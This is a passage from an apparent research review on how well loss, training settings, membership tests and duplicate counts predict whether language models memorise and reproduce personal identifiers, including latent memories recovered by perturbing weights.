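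Prediction was difficult partly because their test required the model used for prediction to get all 32 tokens right, so a passage with 31 correct tokens counted as a miss. Eichin and colleagues instead used loss, which picks up such near misses, and could forecast memorisation in Pythia-1B from a version saved after 10,000 steps, about 7% of training. Loss alone classified 84.4% of their passages correctly, and adding measures of how training updates affected each passage raised this to 90.6%.

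They matched the memorised and non-memorised passages on duplicate counts, so a difference in counts doesn't explain the result. But the sample had only 128 passages, and the improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% amounts to eight passages. Half of the sample was memorised, whereas the share in a real corpus is usually tiny, so 90% accuracy there would produce far more false alarms than correct warnings.

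Borkar and colleagues also found that graded signals carry over between model sizes. A classifier trained on a 0.5-billion-parameter model's memorisation predicted a 14-billion-parameter model's memorisation with an AUROC of 0.965 on web pages, but only 0.734 on chat logs.

### Training settings

Some of what determines memorisation is a property of the training run and not of any identifier. In the *TRAP* study of September 2026, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues changed one setting at a time while fine-tuning on student essays containing real personal details, invented job applications, and clinical cases with invented patient IDs. Most of their results measure how well a score separates details in the training data from similar details outside it:

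normalised AUC = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

This is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. One of the scores, the target reference advantage, compares two models trained on different halves of the data:

advantage = log p(detail, model trained on it) − log p(detail, model trained on the other half)

Anything that both halves teach, such as the format of an address, cancels out.

Memorisation was higher with smaller datasets and longer training. It kept rising after the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out data, up to about ten times that epoch. The effect of a higher learning rate held even between models with the same training loss. Model size had no consistent effect when the researchers stopped each run at its lowest held-out loss.

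Memorisation also depended on the difficulty of the task. In one version of the job applications, the model had to produce a number determined by other details through a hidden rule. The model learned the rule when it was easy, and had memorised almost nothing by the time held-out loss was lowest. If the rule was too hard to learn, the model could reduce its error only by linking each number to the applicant's name.

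The result most relevant to counting concerns rare secrets. The researchers mixed 20 examples containing random numbers into a training set of 2,000. The model memorised those numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone. Alone, the 20 examples reached their lowest held-out loss after one epoch. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept improving that loss for several more epochs, so the model saw each secret more times even though its count in the dataset was the same.

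An auditor can know most of these settings in advance and use them to judge whether a planned run is risky, but can't use them to rank the identifiers within that run, because every identifier shares the same learning rate and dataset size. The target reference advantage does vary between identifiers. The researchers also used it as a defence, by penalising tokens that the model predicted better than its reference did. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance, but the score can't be computed until a reference model has been trained.

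### Privacy scores from the finished model

Noor and colleagues asked whether privacy scores could identify which of their planted email addresses and phone numbers a model would output. They tested loss, exposure and a membership test, which estimates whether a text was in the training data. The table pools results from their four models under ordinary training and under gradient clipping. The value for the count can be calculated from the published extraction rates and group sizes.

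| Signal | AUROC for extraction |
|---|---|
| Count in the fine-tuning data | 0.90 |
| Loss | 0.691 |
| Exposure | 0.689 |
| Membership test | 0.544 |

This comparison uses the same outcome, models and identifiers for every score, and the count is clearly the better predictor. Even in VaultGemma with clipping, where the membership test had its best AUROC (0.791), the count reaches about 0.97. The planted counts vary widely, which favours the count here and throughout this experiment. Among identifiers that occurred only once, the count's AUROC would be 0.5, and any of the other scores might do better.

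The membership test does badly partly because it detects whether text was in the training data, not whether the model can reproduce it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes membership as a one-bit question, whereas extraction produces the text itself. All the planted identifiers were in the training data, so a perfect membership test would give them all the same answer and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for predicting extraction.

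A model may often output a string even when there is little sign that the string was in its training data, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose an address follows an obvious format, and training on it raises its probability from 60% to 65%. The model outputs the address most of the time, but such a small increase is hardly any sign that the address was in the training data.

A text can be detectable as training data and still almost never appear in a model's output. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that 713 of the 1,000 samples that a strong membership attack scored highest were training text. Yet in that comparison, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting a sample, which implies a probability of about one in 100,000 per attempt.

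Noor and colleagues contrast the 0.544 with membership AUROCs above 0.96, but those come from separate runs with different training settings. In the runs behind the table, the membership test separated trained from unseen identifiers only moderately well, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.74. A fairer comparison is Gemma-2-2B under ordinary training, where the test had an AUROC of 0.738 for membership but 0.468 for predicting extraction, slightly worse than chance.

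Loss's poor performance is more surprising, since a model with a very low loss on a phone number should usually output it. One possible reason is that the score also covers the passage around the number, so a predictable passage could have a low loss even if the model had not memorised the number. Exposure would have the same weakness because it ranks each planted item by how well the model predicts it, which may be why the two results are almost identical.

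### Memories that one test misses

All these comparisons treat the result of an extraction test as the truth about what a model has memorised, but the result can change while the model trains on other text. Duan and colleagues followed passages that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B had apparently encountered only once. They gave each saved version of a model 32 tokens from a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the passage's next 64 tokens. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again.

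The researchers tested whether the earlier version already held these passages by adding a little random noise to every weight. They did this 200 times and kept the output closest to the original passage. This recovered many of the hidden passages. It did not recover passages that had stayed unmemorised or that the model had not yet trained on, so picking the best of 200 outputs doesn't explain the result. Taking 200 samples from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the hidden passages.

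Duan and colleagues conclude that further training acts like random noise on a stable memory. The experiments with Enron addresses fit this less well, because their results depended on which text the model trained on next. Some passages were also probably not new to the model when they appeared. The published examples include a website disclaimer and an automatic reply from a help channel, which tend to exist in many versions, and the researchers' filter ignored matches shorter than 30 tokens. An output within 10 edits of the original could still contain the wrong phone number.

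Predictors of memorisation are hard to judge because a model can memorise text without outputting it. If a signal flags an address that the finished model doesn't output, the usual scoring counts a false positive, even though a little more training might make the model output the address. Duan and colleagues found that these hidden passages had a much lower loss than unmemorised ones, so an auditor who has the training data can check for them after training by calculating the loss on each passage.
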